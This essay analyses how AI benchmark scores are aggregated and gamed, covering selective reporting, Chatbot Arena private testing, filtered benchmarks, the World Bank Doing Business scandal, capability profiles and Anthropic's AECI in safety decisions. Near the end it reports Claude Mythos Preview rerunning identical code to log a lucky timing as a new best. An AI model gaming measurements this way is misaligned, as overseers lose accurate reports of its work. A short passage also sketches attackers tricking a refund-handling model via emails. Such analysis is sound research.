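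Besides omitting results, developers can report each benchmark score from whichever version of a model did best on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version of a model scores 90 in coding and 40 in science, and another scores 50 and 80. Each averages 65, but a table that takes the better score on each test shows 90 and 80, an average of 85, which neither version achieves.

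These cases don't show how common the problem is. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than a model's developer reported. To look for a general pattern, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks for which a leading developer had published at least one result with ten for which none had. If developers tuned their models for the tests they report, or reported only the flattering ones, models should do unusually well on the first nine. They found no statistically significant evidence of this. The result makes gross distortion less likely, but nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the data are from 2025.

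### A leaderboard that developers can practise on

Members of the public choose the tasks on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by the company LMArena. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores similar to Elo ratings. Developers don't choose the tasks, so selective reporting ought to be harder.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could still choose which results to publish. It examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena let developers enter unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each did, and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over three months.

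As in the ECI, keeping the best of several results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so luck alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. With that much noise, a developer who enters two identical copies and keeps the better score gains about 6 points on average, and one who enters 27 copies gains about 22.

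In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the two scores were within the expected noise and that the advantage soon disappears. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena is right that the gain shrinks. If a model has 1,000 votes when its developer picks it and gets 3,000 more after release, a lucky gain of 22 points falls to between 5 and 6.

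LMArena also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by far more, because Singh and colleagues had chosen how much the simulated versions differed. This criticism is fair, and their paper gives two different results for the simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

Luck is therefore a small and mostly temporary problem, and real differences between versions are a bigger one. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in their internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, although some of this gap could be noise. LMArena regards such a gain as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the winning version is the one that Arena visitors prefer. It may be no better at accounting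 or physics, and other readers of the leaderboard may not share the visitors' tastes.

Training on Arena data can also raise a score without making a model much better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained one model on several mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, which has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, isn't the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had already cited a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena questions.

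The large developers had much more of this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first public reply missed the main point, which was that developers could still hide their weaker results. This gave them a reason to game the system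 and deprived everyone else of useful information.

### Evaluators who write their own tests

Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI have less reason to favor a particular model. Artificial Analysis chooses and runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself, so a developer can't leave out a bad result. But developers know which tests are in the Index and can train for the skills involved.

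An evaluator can prevent some of this by keeping its questions secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound or whether any developer has seen them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluation, in which an organisation hides some or all of its method.

FrontierMath shows why access matters. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build this mathematics benchmark, then used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but the secrecy kept outsiders from considering OpenAI's role when they judged the benchmark before the release.

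Some benchmark designers are more like an opponent in a war, because they look for what models can't do. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. Before accepting a question, the organisers gave it to the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

This filter lowers scores regardless of the models' general ability. Suppose two equally good models, P and Q, each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and whether one gets a question right is independent of whether the other does. If the organisers drop every question that P answers correctly, 400 remain. P scores 0% on these, while Q answers 240 correctly and scores 60%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so Q would score less than 60%, but it would still score higher than P.

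An author who chooses individual questions can push a model's overall score below its score in its weakest domain. The model with scores of 90, 80 and 40 fails a tenth of the tasks even in its best domain, so it would score zero in all three on a benchmark made only of tasks it fails.

The paper on Humanity's Last Exam takes the models' low scores as a sign of a significant gap between them and human experts. The gap may well have been real, but the early scores were low partly because the filter removed questions that the early models could answer. The filter has less effect on later models, which the organisers couldn't test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% in November 2025, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.1. Because of the filter, a rise from near zero also overstates how much models have improved on hard academic questions in general.

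Developers' tables therefore tend to overstate a model's ability, and filtered benchmarks tend to understate it. Dropping saturated tests, as Artificial Analysis does, also pushes scores down. A headline score that combines developers' results with filtered benchmarks can still be wrong, because the two errors may differ in size.

### What a higher score is worth

A government could raise its CINC by recruiting a huge army and burning more fuel. If the invented State B doubled its army and nothing else changed, its share of the world's soldiers would rise from 6% to 11.3%, and its CINC from 12.5% to 13.4%. It would have to feed and pay the extra soldiers to gain less than one point on an index that hardly anyone outside political science reads. States that build large armies do so to deter or fight other states.

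An AI developer gains much more from a good score. Customers and investors compare models by their rankings. Singh and colleagues say Chatbot Arena holds "enormous sway" over the media and the AI industry.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is a closer parallel than CINC. It rated countries on how cheap and quick their regulations made it to run a company, for example by counting the days it took to enforce a contract. The Bank wanted governments to compete, and its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win" (quoted in Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, *The Power of Ranking*, 2019).

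Governments competed to rise in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Georgia announced that it would climb from 100th place to the top 20 in two years, and Russia planned to go from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than seventy countries set up committees to carry out reforms based on the ranking's indicators, according to LSE's *Manipulation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index* (2021).

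Doshi and colleagues found that countries with such a committee rose about 1.03 places for each reform, while other countries rose about 0.55. They think the committees picked the reforms that the ranking rewarded most. The figures fit that explanation, but governments that set up a committee may also be better at carrying out reforms.

A climb in the ranking didn't always mean that business had become easier. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, which compared the rules on paper with what companies reported. Some companies in countries that ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than companies in countries that ranked high. A government could improve its position by changing the law, whether or not officials followed it.

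The ranking also put pressure on the people who produced it. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the resulting report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), found that China was due to fall from 78th place to 85th in the 2018 edition while the Bank was asking member countries for more capital. After inquiries from the Bank's senior leaders, staff looked for data they could plausibly change. They altered three figures, which raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place.

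For the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would rank above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. The investigators did not accuse any government officials of misconduct. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, told Devex that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The World Bank (2021) ended the report in September 2021.

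China moved seven places when its score changed by less than one point, because many countries had almost the same score. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, found that India's rank had also risen and fallen largely because the Bank added new countries to the sample. The scores of the leading AI models are just as close together, so a developer who gains a point or two by tuning for a test can pass several competitors.

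Doing Business also shows why it is hard to separate gaming from progress. A government that cuts the time it takes to register a company helps entrepreneurs, even if it only wanted a better rank. Likewise, a developer who trains a model for a coding benchmark may make it better at programming. The gain is real if it carries over to work outside the test. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data, the gains mostly did not carry over.

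### When a model does have an opponent

Once a model is in use, some people will try to make it fail. A company might let a model read its customers' emails and issue refunds. Most customers write ordinary emails, and for them an average score describes the model well enough. A thief will write whatever email is most likely to trick the model. If it resists 99% of tricks in English but only 80% in Burmese, the thief will write in Burmese, and the average of 89.5% will overstate how often the model resists the thief's tricks.

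An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a model resists each attempt with a probability of 99%, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The same 99% would be an excellent benchmark score. Attackers learn from each failure, as North Vietnam's generals did, so real attempts aren't independent and the true risk may be higher.

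But a company has defences that don't depend on the model's score. If it blocks an account after ten suspicious emails, the thief's chance of success falls to about 10%. It can also have a person approve large refunds. These measures limit what the thief can do with the model's weakest domain, even though they don't improve the model there.

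## How an evaluation report can summarise capability

An evaluator who accepts these criticisms could replace the headline score with a detailed description of each model. American defence analysts tried this with countries when the US Army wanted to know which ones might one day rival the United States. Some existing indexes were little help because they had rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, although the Soviet Union fell apart from within and Iraq fought very badly. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposed a "national power profile" instead of a ranking.

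### A profile instead of a ranking

The profile has three parts. The first covers a country's resources, such as technology, skilled people and capital. The second covers how well its government and society turn those resources into something usable. The third covers what its armed forces can do.

For the third part, the analysts used ladders of military skill. A navy on the lowest rungs lays mines and patrols its own coast. Further up, it hunts submarines with ships and helicopters, and near the top it strikes targets on land from aircraft carriers. The highest rung is control of the sea through linked sensors and instant communication, which even the US Navy only aspired to at the time. Each rung requires both equipment and the training, maintenance and supplies to use it. A country that buys a carrier but can't train its pilots stays on a lower rung, even though the extra spending would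 raise its CINC score.

Tellis and colleagues warned that some of the data needed for this level of detail might be too difficult to collect, and that specialists on each country would still have to interpret the rest. Their framework allows no "automatic computation" of a country's power and doesn't suit comparisons of many countries. They had not yet tested it on any country when they published it.

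A review by the political scientists Richard Merritt and Dina Zinnes found that most indexes put the same countries at the top, and that indexes with many variables ranked countries no differently from measures with only one. Tellis and colleagues concluded that a simple measure is good enough for deciding which countries deserve a profile. A company could likewise use a headline AI score to pick three models out of seventy, then test those three on its own work.

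### The OECD's nine scales

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues asked AI researchers to break their results down by type of task instead of reporting only an aggregate. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have no total. The OECD rates AI separately on nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence.

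Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding web pages, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. AI reaches a level only if it performs robustly and reliably at that level. According to the OECD, about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts built the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The experts who built the scales used test results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, for example on creativity, which has few formal tests.

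Human abilities hardly change, so the scales should stay meaningful even as benchmarks are replaced. They can also show a weakness that every AI model shares, which can't be found by comparing models only with each other. But expert panels are slow. The published ratings describe AI as of November 2024, and the OECD planned the first update for early 2026.

The ratings also describe the state of the art rather than any particular system. If one program has the best vision and another has the best command of language, the profile combines the two, even though no available system has both strengths. Such a profile is adequate for a ministry planning its schools but doesn't help someone choose a model.

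The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a definition of human-level general intelligence. Under that rule, high levels on some scales can't make up for a low level on another, so an AI at level 5 on eight scales and level 2 on the ninth wouldn't qualify. The rule is stricter in this respect than the average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, although they also require full marks for AGI.

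### One score for each domain

Epoch AI calculates a general ECI and separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit, then finds the capability level that best explains a model's scores on the benchmarks in one domain.

Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 150 and 160, and a model scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. A capability of 160 fits both results, because 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.1 × 10)) is 73% and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The model's Math ECI is therefore 160 before any rescaling. If its general ECI is 155, it is better at mathematics than you would expect from its overall level.

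Results for Anthropic's models show why this breakdown is useful. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than on the general ECI, and lower in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had Math ECIs within one point of their general scores.

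However, the domain scores show only how uneven a model is compared with two reference models. Epoch AI rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, the same as on the general index, which makes those two models look perfectly even. If every model were twice as good at mathematics as at programming by human standards, the domain scores wouldn't show it. They also can't show which domain is improving faster over the long run, because the rescaling gives every domain the same overall pace.

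A domain score can also be based on as few as two benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample from the model's results, with replacement, and refitting the capability. With two results, a quarter of the samples contain only the first result and another quarter only the second. The interval then mostly reflects how far apart the capability estimates from the two benchmarks are, and is little guide to how the model would do on a third.

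### Indexes for professions

Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for finance, law, healthcare, engineering, economics, and strategy and operations. Most of their components also appear in the Intelligence Index, but the weights depend on how often each skill comes up in that field's work. Carrying out office workflows counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the law index.

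These weights can change which model comes first. In January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, with a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. The Legal Index gives knowledge a weight of 30% and the avoidance of hallucinations 15%, while the Strategy & Ops Index gives them 25% and 5%. If both models did as well on questions about law and business as on the whole test, these two skills would earn them:

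| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Index | 0.30 × 54 + 0.15 × 12 = 18.0 | 0.30 × 43 + 0.15 × 42 = 19.2 |
| Strategy & Ops Index | 0.25 × 54 + 0.05 × 12 = 14.1 | 0.25 × 43 + 0.05 × 42 = 12.9 |

Claude gains more in law, where an invented case can ruin an argument, and Gemini gains more in operations.

A skill can matter more than its frequency suggests. Avoiding hallucinations counts for 10% in the healthcare index, less than in law or finance, although an invented drug dose can kill someone. The indexes also test less professional work than their names suggest. The Legal Index doesn't include Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's own test of legal documents, and much of it comes from general tests that also count towards the finance index. For a law firm, the Legal Index is a better guess at how a model will perform than the Intelligence Index, but the firm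 should still try the model on a few old cases.

### Matching models to tasks

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts by rating the abilities that each task requires. It uses 18 abilities defined in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. A written guide for each ability explains how to rate the level required. The ADeLe Team then plots a model's success rate against these levels, which shows how demanding a task can get before the model starts to fail.

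A user can rate a new task in the same way and compare it with the model's profile. If a contract question needs a high level of legal knowledge, and the model usually fails questions that need more than a moderate level, its answer is probably wrong, however good its reasoning.

The ADeLe Team tested such forecasts on 15 models. They measured how often the method gave a higher probability of success to a task the model solved than to one it failed, so guessing would score 50% and perfect forecasts 100%. The average was about 82% for familiar kinds of task and about 80% for kinds the method hadn't seen before. A headline score can't make such forecasts by itself, because it is the same number for an easy task and a hard one.

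ADeLe can also check what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to test with those their questions require. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had nothing in common, and the highest overlap was 40%. For example, a reading test might mostly measure background knowledge. A domain score made from such tests would be mislabelled, so sorting benchmarks into domains by name isn't enough.

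All 15 models date from before March 2025, when the ADeLe Team first published the method. The team says the method needs a new version for today's much stronger models. It also requires someone to rate every task on 18 scales. But its levels describe tasks, so they don't change when new models arrive, unlike the ECI's difficulties.

### The case for keeping one number

A profile is harder to compare than a total. Seventy models with nine results each make 630 numbers, and few readers will go through them. A list of separate results also lets developers advertise whichever one suits them, and with 18 abilities to choose from, most models will be near the top in something. A total with weights fixed in advance prevents developers from choosing in this way.

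A single number can also remain useful after individual benchmarks saturate, as the ECI does by keeping saturated tests in the fit. Measuring whether AI is improving faster than it did three years ago requires some scale of this kind.

If evaluators don't publish a total, somebody will probably compute one, as the OECD itself has done. OECD (2026) compares the nine indicators with what different occupations require, and dig.watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the results include a "total gap index" for each occupation. Office and administrative work has the smallest gap. The paper was meant to show which jobs are most exposed to AI, and ranking jobs is hard without merging the scales.

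An evaluation report would do better to publish the total next to its components, as Correlates of War does with CINC, and to show how much the total depends on how it was constructed.

### How firm a ranking is

The handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission recommends testing an index by changing the decisions that went into it. The builder lists the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the weights, the method of averaging and the indicators included, then recalculates the ranking under the alternatives to see how far each country moves. A country's rank is fairly firm if it stays between third and fifth place, but its exact rank means very little if it moves between third and twentieth.

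Even a simple version of this test is informative. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1 Sol by 58 to 55 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index but trailed it in science by 59.8 to 62.4. Outside science, it must therefore have averaged about 57.4 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 52.5. The two models would draw level if science counted for w of the total, where:

59.8 × w + 57.4 × (1 − w) = 62.4 × w + 52.5 × (1 − w)

This gives w = 65%, though it could be anywhere from 58% to 70% because Artificial Analysis rounds the totals. The actual weight is 25%, so no reasonable weight for science would reverse the order, but a different split of the remaining 75% might.

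The other common test is to leave indicators out. Anthropic does this with its own version of the ECI, which it recalculates 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives these results:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
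| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |

The intervals are about ten points wide and the models are less than three points apart, so a different choice of benchmarks could well have changed the order. Overlapping intervals don't prove that it would, because leaving out one hard benchmark might raise all three scores together and keep the order the same. It would be more useful to report how often Claude Mythos 5.1 came out ahead of Claude Opus 5 in the 100 recalculations.

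Neither test can reveal a weakness in a skill that no benchmark covers.

### A headline score in a safety decision

Anthropic uses the AECI, its version of the ECI, to help assess one of the catastrophic risks covered by its Responsible Scaling Policy, that AI might take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. According to the September system card, a model crosses the threshold for this risk if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. The AECI serves as evidence on the second condition.

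Anthropic introduced the index in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The index covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best models' scores up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the chosen date as before it.

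The answer depended heavily on where the lines met. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, gives the three results:

| The lines meet at | Earlier rise per year | Later rise per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The last ratio depends on the slope between the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which was released about two months later. An error of two points in either score would change that slope by about 12 points a year. The scores were also uncertain because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for the new model. Anthropic warned that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

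Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the company had used the model extensively in its own work and found that it was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also concluded that AI had not caused the faster progress. The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains, who said AI had not helped much in making them. Staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would make progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power.

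In September, Anthropic took the newer scores as a sign that Claude Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since returned to its old pace. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company, disagreed in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

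Part of the disagreement may come from measuring over different periods. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year and a single breakthrough adds 8 more. Over six months that include the breakthrough, scores rise by 15.5 points, about twice the normal pace. Over two years that include it, they rise by 38 points, only about 1.3 times the normal pace. Scores from later models should show whether the faster pace lasts, but a safety rule that depends on those scores may take effect too late.

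The choice of models also affects the estimate. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. An online essay, *Over eight months of progress in two*, had suggested that Anthropic might tune its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

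Others think Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the policy's test, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its results meet that test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's decision that its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not cross the threshold. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

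An aggregate is better than any single benchmark for judging the overall pace of progress, because most benchmarks saturate within the period that matters. But comparing slopes only works if each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress, and Lewis attacked that assumption. A finding that the pace of progress has doubled could therefore depend partly on the curve in the formula.

The threshold of 2 also falls well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the AECI alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The index works better as a trigger for investigation. For example, if the ratio stays above 1.5, the company could be required to bring in outside investigators and give them the unredacted evidence on causes, and the decision would then rest on their findings.

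The other condition, replacing researchers, needs different evidence, such as the mistakes a model makes in daily work. In April, Anthropic described a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was asked to make a program faster. The model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best although the typical time was about 7.58. A competent researcher wouldn't do this, and nobody could have predicted it from an AECI score.

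### Thresholds for particular dangers

An aggregate score is a poor guide to a particular danger. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were only 1.25 points apart on the AECI in September, but Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 substantially better on almost all of the hacking tests it reported. A company that had set its safety threshold for hacking in AECI points would have treated the two models as nearly equal. Epoch AI's general ECI has a similar limitation because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 for its Cyber ECI.

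For misuse, the strongest relevant domain matters more than the average. But a single danger can require several skills, and the weakest of these may then limit the model. A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for biology and chemistry, if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 was good at finding and recombining published knowledge, but that it rarely had new ideas and overlooked how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic judged that it fell short of the threshold.

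An average would have let the model's knowledge make up for its lack of ideas, which would overstate the danger. A minimum over all domains would be just as misleading, since a model that is bad at poetry can still be dangerous in a laboratory. For each danger, the report should take the minimum over the skills required, and then give the most serious of these results. Even this assumes that the user can't supply the missing skill. A biologist with good ideas but little time to read might be the person Mythos 5.1 would help most.

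### A summary for an invented model

Suppose an evaluator tests three models, M, N and O, in four domains and gives each domain a weight of 25%.

| | Coding | Office work | Science | Factual questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 74 | 62 | 58 | 38 | 58 |
| Model N | 60 | 60 | 56 | 52 | 57 |
| Model O | 64 | 54 | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Each domain has about 600 separate tasks, which gives every domain score a standard error of about 2 points, and the average of four scores one of about 1 point. The summary for Model M could then read:

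| Item | Result for Model M |
|---|---|
| Headline score | 58, with a 95% interval of 56 to 60 |
| Rank | First of three, 1 point ahead of Model N |
| Domain scores | Coding 74, office work 62, science 58, factual questions 38 |
| Weakest domain | Factual questions, 14 points behind Model N |
| Not tested | Speech, languages other than English, tasks longer than a day, resistance to attackers |
| Rank if one domain is left out | First in three cases, second without coding |
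| Rank if one domain's weight rises to 40% | First in three cases, second if it is factual questions |
| Rank with the geometric mean | Second, at 56.4 to Model N's 56.9 |
| Test conditions | Maximum effort, $3 per task, run by the evaluator |

The interval covers only the uncertainty from which tasks the evaluator sampled. Even with these domains and weights, that uncertainty leaves about a one in four chance that Model N is really as good as Model M or better. The three lines on rank cover the evaluator's own choices, such as the weights. Factual questions need only slightly more than 30% of the weight, with the rest spread evenly, for Model N to take the lead.

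The evaluator can also compare the models under every possible set of weights. If all sets are equally likely, Model M beats Model N in 62% of them and Model O in 84%. So its lead over Model O is fairly firm, but its lead over Model N depends mostly on what the reader needs.

A software company can see from this summary that Model M suits it best, because it leads in coding by 10 points. A library that wants reliable answers should pick Model N, which ranks second. A call centre should choose neither until somebody has tested them on speech.
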